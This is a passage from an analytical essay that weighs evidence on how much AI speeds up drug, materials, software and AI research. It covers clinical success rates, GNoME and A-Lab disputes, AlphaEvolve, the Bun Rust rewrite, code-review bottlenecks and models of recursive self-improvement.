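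Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so on this schedule the drug would take almost 11 years. Discovery at the usual pace would have added 1 to 2.5 years, so the whole project would be 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast, close to the result of the calculation above. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after discovery "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

Much of the development time has little to do with biology. The company finished its first human tests about 30 months after it started looking for a target. It then took roughly four years to reach phase 3, although patients in the trial in between took the drug for only 12 weeks. In phase 3, finding patients will take longer than treating them. With about 50 hospitals and clinics, each needs to enrol one patient every four months. AI that found eligible patients sooner could save more time than even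 faster drug-design software.

### Do AI-discovered drugs fail less often?

The most cited evidence is a 2024 analysis by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* According to the summary in *Redefining drug discovery*, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules (88%) had succeeded in phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with 40 to 65% of drugs in general. Only ten molecules had reached phase 2, where the success rate was about 40%, close to the historical average that the analysis used.

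With so few drugs, the true success rates could be quite different. The 95% confidence intervals are about 68 to 97% for phase 1 and 12 to 74% for phase 2. The phase 1 rate therefore seems to differ from the average drug's, but the phase 2 rate is compatible with AI having doubled the chance of success or cut it by more than half.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how long it stays in the body. AI models can learn to predict such properties from data on thousands of earlier compounds. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the molecule's target helps patients. That depends on whether biologists were right about the disease, and even a well-designed molecule will fail if they chose the wrong target.

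The gain in phase 1 may not come from AI. Andreas Bender and colleagues argue in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. It would be fairer to compare each AI drug with conventional drugs aimed at the same target. Small companies also need good news to raise money, which may make them more willing than large firms to call a phase 1 trial a success and carry on.

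Chemists at the British company Exscientia made and tested only 163 molecules to find EXS21546, a cancer drug that blocks a receptor called A2A. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia later stopped the programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had limited effect. The same review also notes weak results for Recursion's REC-994. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, July 2026) describes a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial.

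Newer totals are less reliable than the 2024 analysis. An earlier count found that 75 AI-discovered drugs had entered trials since 2015 and 67 were still in trials in 2023, mostly in phases 1 and 2. The website Live in the Future repeats a blog's figure of more than 173 programmes in early 2026, with 15 to 20 due to enter phase 3 during the year. But Insilico described its September trial as the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Both can be right only if the blog used a much looser definition. A reliable breakdown by phase, with current success rates, would be more useful than another total.

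### Has any AI drug won approval?

By mid-November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the pill completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for a rival pill, and that the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027. People disagree about whether approval would count as a success for AI, because Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, which chemists used long before the current wave of AI.

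China has conditionally approved a drug that its developers credit partly to AI. People's Daily's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026) reported the decision in early September. The pill, developed at Westlake University in Hangzhou, treats mild and moderate COVID-19 by blocking an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself.

刘园园 (2026), in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, a Chinese news report, explains what AI did. The team started with a library of 49 billion compounds, each with its own DNA tag, so that chemists could mix them with the target, keep the ones that stuck and identify those by their tags. AI models helped set the conditions for this step, which left just over 100 compounds. Another model picked nine of those to make, and six strongly blocked the enzyme. The team then spent two years improving the best one, retraining the model on each round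 of experiments. Nobody made the compounds that the model passed over, so this result doesn't show how much better the model did than a chemist would have.

The project took three and a half years from discovery to the end of clinical trials, compared with the usual decade or more. But COVID-19 is unusually quick to study because patients recover or get worse within days, and drug companies already knew that blocking this enzyme works. Pfizer had taken Paxlovid, its own pill against the same enzyme, to emergency authorisation in under two years, helped by earlier work on a related virus. Huang Jing, one of the Westlake scientists, told the Chinese reporter that AI has clearly cut costs but has not yet transformed drug development as a whole, because companies tend to use it for one early step.

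### Predicted crystals and a robot chemist

A new material needs no clinical trial, so faster discovery should matter more than it does for drugs. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, a specialised scientific model that predicts which crystals would be stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into a mixture of other known substances.

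GNoME starts with candidate crystals, many of which are known crystals with some elements swapped. A neural network estimates each one's energy, and the team checks the promising ones with a much slower quantum-mechanical calculation. The results go back into the network's training data, which improves the next round. By the end, more than 80% of the crystals the network picked passed the check. The process yielded 2.2 million new structures. The most stable of these number about 381,000, compared with about 48,000 stable crystals known from earlier work.

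All of this work was done on computers. Merchant and colleagues found that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is good evidence that the method works but doesn't show that GNoME led anyone to make them.

Materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Some were trivial variations on known substances, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to the word "materials", which they thought should mean substances with some demonstrated use. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of predictions that laboratories had confirmed. The two sides are largely discussing different things, since a crystal can be stable without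 being useful.

A companion paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), describes the next step, making the predicted materials. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues in Berkeley, California, built A-Lab, an automated laboratory for inorganic powders. Software trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the products scattered X-rays. If a recipe failed, another program proposed a different one. The team originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

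The dispute about A-Lab concerns how its software identified the lab's products. Every crystal scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern, and the software looked for the pattern that the predicted crystal should produce. A prediction might put iron and manganese in separate, regular positions, but in a furnace the two metals often mix at random across those positions. The ordered and mixed crystals can produce almost identical patterns, and the mixed one may have been known for decades.

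In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined each of A-Lab's products. They found that many patterns matched the predictions poorly, and judged that about two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Ceder conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, but maintained that A-Lab's purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

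This criticism only slightly weakens the work as a demonstration of robotics, because A-Lab did plan and run hundreds of experiments with little human help. But the work is not good evidence of faster discovery, since the step that went wrong was validation. Speed would be a problem even without the dispute. At 58 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals.

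### Microsoft's coolant, battery material and quantum chip

Industrial projects usually begin with a specific product, which avoids some of these objections. In *Transforming R&D with agentic AI* (2025), Microsoft introduced Discovery, a system of AI agents and simulation tools for research, and described how its scientists had used it to look for a coolant. Some data centres cool their computers by submerging them in liquid, but many suitable liquids contain PFAS, chemicals that persist in the environment for a very long time. The search for a PFAS-free liquid took about 200 hours. Chemists then made the leading candidate in under four months, and Microsoft showed a computer running submerged in it.

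If both times are right, the computer search took a little over eight days and making the liquid took most of the remaining time. A data centre operator would also want to know whether the liquid corrodes circuit boards over several years, whether it is safe to handle and what it costs per tonne.

Like the invented company in the first section, an earlier Microsoft project looked for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that lets ions through. According to *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026), AI models cut 32.6 million hypothetical materials to about 500,000. AI and physics simulations together reduced these to about 800 and then 150, and further filters and expert judgement left 18. Scientists then made and tested the leading candidate. The whole process took under nine months, and Microsoft applied for a patent. Microsoft says such work would normally take years, but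 nobody ran the same search without AI for comparison.

The most ambitious claim is about Majorana 2, Microsoft's latest quantum processor. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *When AI enters the R&D lab*, reports that AI agents helped Microsoft design a new combination of materials for it, with lead replacing aluminium. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which lose that information when their surroundings disturb them. Microsoft says the qubits now last about 20 seconds on average, more than a thousand times longer than those in Majorana 1.

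AI's contribution to this improvement is hard to determine. Physicists have long known that lead remains a superconductor at higher temperatures than aluminium, so they had reason to try it even without AI. Microsoft had also been working on this type of quantum computer for about 20 years, and its agents could draw on what the company had learned. Other researchers still question whether the chips contain the special states of matter the design relies on. Microsoft rejects their criticism and is giving DARPA, the US military's research agency, access to the hardware for independent tests.

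| Project | Predicted or designed | Made | Tested | Used in a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | 381,000 stable crystals | 736, independently by others | stability, by calculation | none known |
| A-Lab | 58 targets | 41 by its own count | X-ray patterns, disputed | no |
| Battery electrolyte | 18 finalists from 32.6 million | leading candidate | in the laboratory | patent application |
| Coolant | in about 200 hours | leading candidate | with a running computer | prototype |
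| Majorana 2 | materials based on lead | a working chip | by Microsoft; DARPA to follow | experimental processor |

Microsoft's three projects show that AI-assisted searches can lead to physical objects within months. But companies rarely announce searches that find nothing useful.

### What happened to firms that installed AI

Company-wide data are less prone to this problem because they include failures. Acharya and colleagues studied 2,600 publicly listed American companies with at least one patent, and the 791,040 patents those companies filed between 2011 and 2021. Earlier researchers often inferred AI use from job advertisements, but Acharya and colleagues counted a company as an adopter from the year its first AI product appeared in a commercial database of software installed at companies' sites. By this measure, 518 companies (20%) adopted AI.

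The economists compared the change in each adopter's patents with the change at companies that had not yet adopted AI. Three years after adoption, adopters were filing 19% more patents than they would have if they had followed the other companies' trend. Patents per inventor rose by 18%, as did patents per dollar of R&D. Other patents also cited the adopters' patents more often. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes it less likely that the adopters were already improving faster.

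Adopters also became 8.9% more productive relative to the other companies, after adjusting for labour and capital. Part of this gap came from a fall in the other companies' productivity, perhaps because they lost business to the adopters. Taking that fall into account, Acharya and colleagues estimate that AI raised productivity across the economy by about 0.61% in a typical year after adoption, which is about as much as Acemoglu predicted for a whole decade.

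There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, knowing that a company installed a product tells us little about who uses it. Adoption rates were among the highest in transport, retail and entertainment, where a company may use machine learning to predict demand rather than to invent anything. Second, AI adoption and patenting could have a common cause. A new chief executive who wants more innovation might buy AI software, hire inventors and encourage them to file patents, all in the same year. Adopters did hire more inventors and spend more on R&D.

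To deal with this, the economists looked at companies that already tended to hire from universities strong in AI research in 2010. Those companies were more likely to adopt AI later, for reasons that probably had little to do with their plans at the time, and they too filed more patents. But graduates of such universities also tend to be good at software and statistics, skills that became more valuable over the same decade. This check also compares different companies rather than the same company before and after adoption, so it lacks one of the main strengths of the first comparison.

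The results on the character of the patents need even more caution. Adopters' patents appeared to draw on a wider range of fields, and their originality score rose by 22%, but the economists gave companies a score of zero in years without patents. A company that went from no patents to one would therefore seem to have become much more original.

The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the study covers machine-learning tools that companies had to adapt to their own data. Larger companies did not gain more from these tools than smaller ones. Companies with a single line of business improved more than diversified ones on several measures, such as the number of claims in each patent. Acharya and colleagues suggest that focused companies have more consistent data and fewer departments to coordinate. Language models need less adaptation to a company's data, so large, diversified companies might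 be at less of a disadvantage with them.

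## What has AI changed in technology companies' own engineering?

Technology companies can use AI to improve their own software and data centres without most of the delays that slow the development of drugs and materials. Engineers can test new software in minutes, copy it to a million machines as easily as to one, and undo it if it fails. For example, an engineer with a new rule for assigning jobs to servers can try it on records of last month's jobs, then on a few machines, then everywhere. The company owns the systems it is improving, so it doesn't need a regulator's approval or new customers to benefit. As Google DeepMind points out, AI agents are also particularly good at programming, because they have an enormous amount of code to learn from and a computer can usually check the result.

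### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

Google has published the most exact figures, for AlphaEvolve, its system that improves programs by repeatedly rewriting and scoring them. One of its first uses was to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to Google's servers. A server that has run out of memory can't take on another job even if half of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a rule for matching jobs to servers that wastes less of this idle capacity. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule is a short piece of readable code, so engineers can see why it places a job on a particular server and fix it if necessary.

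Google doesn't say what the 0.7% is worth. If its servers cost $100 billion and last five years, or $20 billion a year, the rule recovers capacity worth $700 million, or $140 million a year. The $100 billion is a guess, but a plausible one, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent roughly $90 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. The saving would be smaller if most of the recovered capacity were on ordinary processors, because AI chips account for much of the cost.

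A 0.7% gain is an excellent result for one rule, but it doesn't make Google's computing capacity grow much faster. If capacity grows by 50% a year, Google adds that much about every six days.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the language model it runs on, by finding a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication. This made that code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By the bottleneck formula, the code must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. In another test, AlphaEvolve made a version of FlashAttention, a widely used component of language models, up to 32.5% faster. Google DeepMind says this kind of optimisation used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. The acceleration factor is therefore large for the engineer's task but close to 1 for the training run.

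AlphaEvolve's first change to a chip was a small one, removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, the chip Google designs for AI. Engineers checked that the circuit still worked correctly. According to the technical paper by Novikov and colleagues, software that Google uses later in the design process independently found the same improvement. AlphaEvolve therefore gave the designers earlier feedback but probably didn't improve the final chip.

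A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described more substantial uses. Engineers now regularly use the system to design the next generation of TPUs, and have built one of its circuit designs, which chief scientist Jeff Dean calls counterintuitive, into the chip. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had taken people months. It cut the extra data that Spanner, Google's large database, writes to storage for each request by 20%. It also suggested ways to reduce the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

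Percentages like these can mislead if the totals they apply to aren't given. FM Logistic, a customer of Google's cloud business, used AlphaEvolve to improve its delivery routes by 10.4%, which saves just over 15,000 kilometres a year. The routes must therefore total only about 150,000 kilometres a year, not much more than one long-distance lorry might cover. The 0.7% saving at Google is worth far more. Google DeepMind gives a success rate for AlphaEvolve's work on open mathematical problems but not for its engineering work, so outsiders can't tell how often a search for savings finds nothing.

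### Laying out chips

Google also uses AI to decide where to put the parts of a chip, which include large blocks of memory and millions of logic circuits. If designers place connected parts far apart, signals travel along longer wires, which makes the chip slower and wastes power. Engineers can spend weeks or months on a good layout.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google, describes a neural network that places a chip's memory blocks one at a time. The network learns from a score it receives for each finished layout, based on estimated wire length and crowding. The team reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. Google later named the system AlphaChip and said it had cut wire length by about 3 to 6% compared with experts' layouts on three generations of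 TPU.

Other chip researchers doubted that the method was better than older software. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method from the published description and code. They found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, often produced better layouts. Igor Markov, another specialist, argued that the original paper omitted data and details needed to check it. The journal *Nature* warned readers in 2023 that the original paper's claims were in question. It finished its review the next year and let the paper stand, with an addendum.

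Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the pre-training, in which the network is trained on other chips, and used much less computing power. The objection is serious because learning from earlier chips was the main point of the method. But it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best conventional software on the same chip. Google's reported gains are over human experts, and the TPU designs are secret, so outsiders can't run the comparison.

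Google still uses AlphaChip, though how it compares with conventional tools is still disputed. Other chip companies can buy other AI layout tools from Synopsys and Cadence, the leading makers of chip-design software.

### Rewriting whole programs

In 2026 several companies, including Shopify and X, rewrote large programs from scratch, which programmers have long regarded as a mistake. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, recalls that in 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. A rewrite keeps engineers busy for a year or more and leaves users with roughly the program they already had.

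One striking case is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that it kept crashing or leaking memory because Zig, the language it was written in, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. The Rust compiler rejects code that contains many of these errors.

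Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical patterns from one language to the other, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. The first full attempt went wrong within minutes because the agents were undoing each other's work, so he restricted which commands they could use.

At the peak of Bun's rewrite in Rust, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others saw only the new code and looked for reasons it would fail. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and none of it compiled at first. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. The copies then worked through Bun's test suite until every test passed on all six types of machine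 Bun supports.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took a more gradual approach with the software that runs its Copilot agent. Engineers replaced it piece by piece while still releasing new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) reports that the software, in its ordinary configuration, ran three to six times faster in GitHub's benchmarks. GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents", but Jovanović points out that teammates wrote the parts that connect the software to other programs and reviewed the work, although nobody read all of the new code.

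| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI | about $165,000 at list prices | about $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | three engineers for about a year | a whole team for a year or two |

The last row contains guesses by the engineers in charge, Sumner and GitHub's Stephen Toub, whom Downie (2026) quotes in *Making the migration affordable*. Both work for companies that sell AI coding tools. Sumner also says he would never have rewritten Bun without AI, because his team could not have paused bug fixes for a year.

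How much faster the Bun project went depends on what counts as finished. The 11-day figure runs until Sumner made the Rust version the main one, which he distinguishes from releasing it. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code started using it on 17 June and that barely anyone noticed, which is a good sign for a rewrite. But Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that Bun had still not put out a numbered public release by 27 July, and that the number of unmerged code changes from Bun's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days.

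| Finish line | Days since the start | Acceleration factor, compared with a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rust version becomes the main one | 11 | 33 |
| In use inside Claude Code | 45 | 8 |
| Numbered public release | more than 85 | less than 4.3 |

This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because a version that people wrote in a year would also have needed time for testing before release.

Translating a program is much easier than inventing a product, because the old program already shows nearly everything the new one should do. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests work whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. They make over a million checks on a single type of machine. Like the scoring function in AlphaEvolve, they let the agents try something, see whether it works and try again. The team can also divide the work by file, and the program already has users.

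A team building a new product has none of this. It has to decide what the program is for, and no test can show whether people will want the result.

A million checks still missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 that the rewrite introduced and his team later fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, an instruction inside a certain kind of safety check always runs in Zig, but Rust removes the equivalent check from the finished program, along with the instruction inside it.

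### A company that set out to double its output

Rewrites are unusual projects that companies choose to publicise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary work at a mid-sized company that makes software for other businesses. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before they are added to the main program. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

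At one company, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The researchers can't tell how much of this came from AI, because part of the rise reached all developers at once. Comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month removes the shared rise and gives a factor of about 1.46. The researchers put AI's effect on the company's output between these two factors, since better models or AI reviewers may have caused some of the shared rise. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. These methods probably understate the effect, because they count none of the general rise in early 2026 as an effect of AI.

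Programmers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, so quality did not obviously collapse. But this measure can miss a bug that takes a year to appear, or code that nobody understands well enough to change.

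Output rose by only about 12% when developers first started using AI, and then kept rising as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. That difference may arise because productive people use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The smaller gain in older projects fits METR's finding that early-2025 tools slowed down programmers working on mature code they knew well.

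By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer who submitted code, up from $42 the previous July. The cost per pull request rose from less than $2 to about $19. The spending is still small next to a programmer's salary, but it rose much faster than output.

This company was probably close to a best case because it had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. He and colleagues also cite a study of 16,223 engineers at Microsoft, who submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Engineers may use AI most when they have the most code to write, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

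### From written code to shipped software

A pull request is only one step towards a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happens at later steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with people who might be using AI privately. The table shows output after developers adopted all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

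| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The two studies are consistent because the study by He and colleagues stopped at pull requests, where Demirer and colleagues also found a large gain. The gain shrinks mostly after that stage. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms found the same pattern.

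Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next step is 0.25, so more code is a poor replacement for the people who review it and prepare it for release. By the formula given earlier, this elasticity would limit the gain to a factor of 2.5 if AI did half the work at no cost.

Counting releases probably overstates the loss. Many teams release on a fixed schedule, such as once a month, and include more changes in a release when more are ready. With 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases, each release would contain almost twice as many changes. A major new version and a small correction also each count as one release.

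Some of the gain is lost to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company kept up mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
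| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Those written with AI help also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for size.

The same shift is visible in public code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing when there is any. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations with AI projects, found more human review. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. That gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for how much each person contributed. But reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines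 on both kinds of change, so they may be reading less carefully even where the review rate has held up.

Integration, or making separate changes work together, also takes more effort as output grows. Ten unfinished changes form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 25 changes form 300. Most pairs don't conflict because they touch different parts of the program, but engineers still have to find the ones that do.

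Teams also have to decide what to build. If a team used to spend two weeks programming a feature and two weeks asking customers what they needed, making the programming instant would only double its speed. More code does not necessarily speed up a research organisation either. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code.

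Finally, people have to want the software. Demirer and colleagues looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional apps may be worse than the earlier ones, or people may need more time to find them, but the data can't show which.

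These figures exclude software that companies write for their own use, where finding users is less of an obstacle. When AlphaEvolve finds a better rule for Borg, Google can deploy it on every server without persuading outside users to adopt it.

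## Is AI speeding up AI research itself?

AI companies can also use AI to build the next AI model. Most of this work takes place on computers, where researchers write code, prepare data, train small models to test ideas and compare the results. The companies already have the strongest models and the people who know them best. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

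This use of AI could also compound, because a better AI model can help build a still better one, while a better rule for assigning jobs to servers saves the same amount every day. This process is called recursive self-improvement. People use the phrase for anything from AI that writes some of the code to AI that designs its successor alone, so Cunningham and colleagues ask more precisely whether AI would keep speeding up its own progress if a company hired no more researchers and bought no more chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

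### Two feedback loops

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as companies need less computing power to train an AI system of a given ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the computing power needed to train a system as capable as GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700.

In the first feedback loop, past improvements affect how easy it is to find new ones. The exponent φ in the idea production function represents this effect. In the second, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds further improvements faster.

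A loop's strength is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when algorithms become 1% better. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, but if they total less than 1, the growth rate falls unless the company adds people or chips.

The table shows how long later doublings of efficiency take with a fixed number of researchers and chips, assuming that φ is 0 and the first doubling takes a year.

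| Doubling of efficiency | No help from AI (strength 0) | Below the threshold (0.6) | Above the threshold (1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| Third | 48 months | 21 months | 8 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 28 months | 6 months |
| Fifth | 192 months | 36 months | 5 months |
| All five | 31 years | 9.4 years | 3.4 years |

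AI can therefore greatly speed up AI research without reaching the threshold. With a strength of 0.6, each doubling takes longer than the last, but five doublings still take less than a third as long as they would without AI. With a strength of 1.3, the formula produces infinitely many doublings within 5.3 years, which no real process could do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that such growth usually levels off long before it becomes infinite, but that nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

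Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's real strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. With these numbers, the loop reaches the threshold if each extra point makes AI research about 15% more productive.

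Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, which implies a strength of roughly 0.6. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over the same 16 points.

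The engineers probably overestimated how much AI raised their productivity, for the same reasons as METR's programmers. If AI only doubled their productivity, the gain was about 4% per point. But both figures are averages over more than a year, and the latest points may represent larger gains than the first ones.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, the strength would be about 1.2, and AI progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. Their conclusion that AI progress has not reached this point therefore depends heavily on which published estimate is right.

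### What could weaken the loop

The core loop can also get stronger or weaker over time. If AI writes excellent code but chooses poor research questions, progress will be limited by the time available from people who can choose good ones.

Computing power may be a tighter limit. Testing an idea for training a better model usually requires training one. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Like the battery company, a company with ten times as many automated researchers and the same chips would have more proposals than it could test. Those researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

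Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some methods help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company with a fixed supply of chips might never reach the scale at which its best ideas help most. Davidson thinks this limit will slow progress only slightly, because companies probably remeasure their algorithmic progress every few months.

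Data may matter more than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. AI can help filter data and write training exercises, but removing a bad web page from the data helps only once. The experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, so the proportions may differ at the leading companies.

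AI may also improve only some parts of the process, in which case progress would speed up and then slow down. For example, if a piece of code already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast.

However, better models also bring in more revenue and investment, which companies can use to buy more chips and data. This third loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone, though building data centres takes longer than changing code.

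Cunningham and colleagues also warn that progress could accelerate only in narrow abilities. AI might improve rapidly at writing and optimising code, where a computer can score the result, without improving much at running clinical trials. AI research would then speed up well before most other R&D.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models that treat research effort as a single quantity. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

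AI's effect on research output depends on how many research tasks it can do and how cheaply it runs, and progress in one cannot indefinitely make up for a lack of progress in the other. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of 300 more. If AI can do half of the research tasks, even unlimited free AI labour would raise output at most 5.9 times, because people still have to do the other half. That figure comes from the elasticity formula given earlier, with Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61. If AI could do every task but became no cheaper to run, output could rise at most fourfold, to the work of 400 researchers.

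Self-sustaining acceleration in this model requires two ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = shrinkage of the human-only share of tasks / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is multiplying by about 2.5 a year and research effort by about 2.4, which are continuously compounded growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the threshold. Across his range for efficiency growth, the return would run from 0.49 to 2.35.

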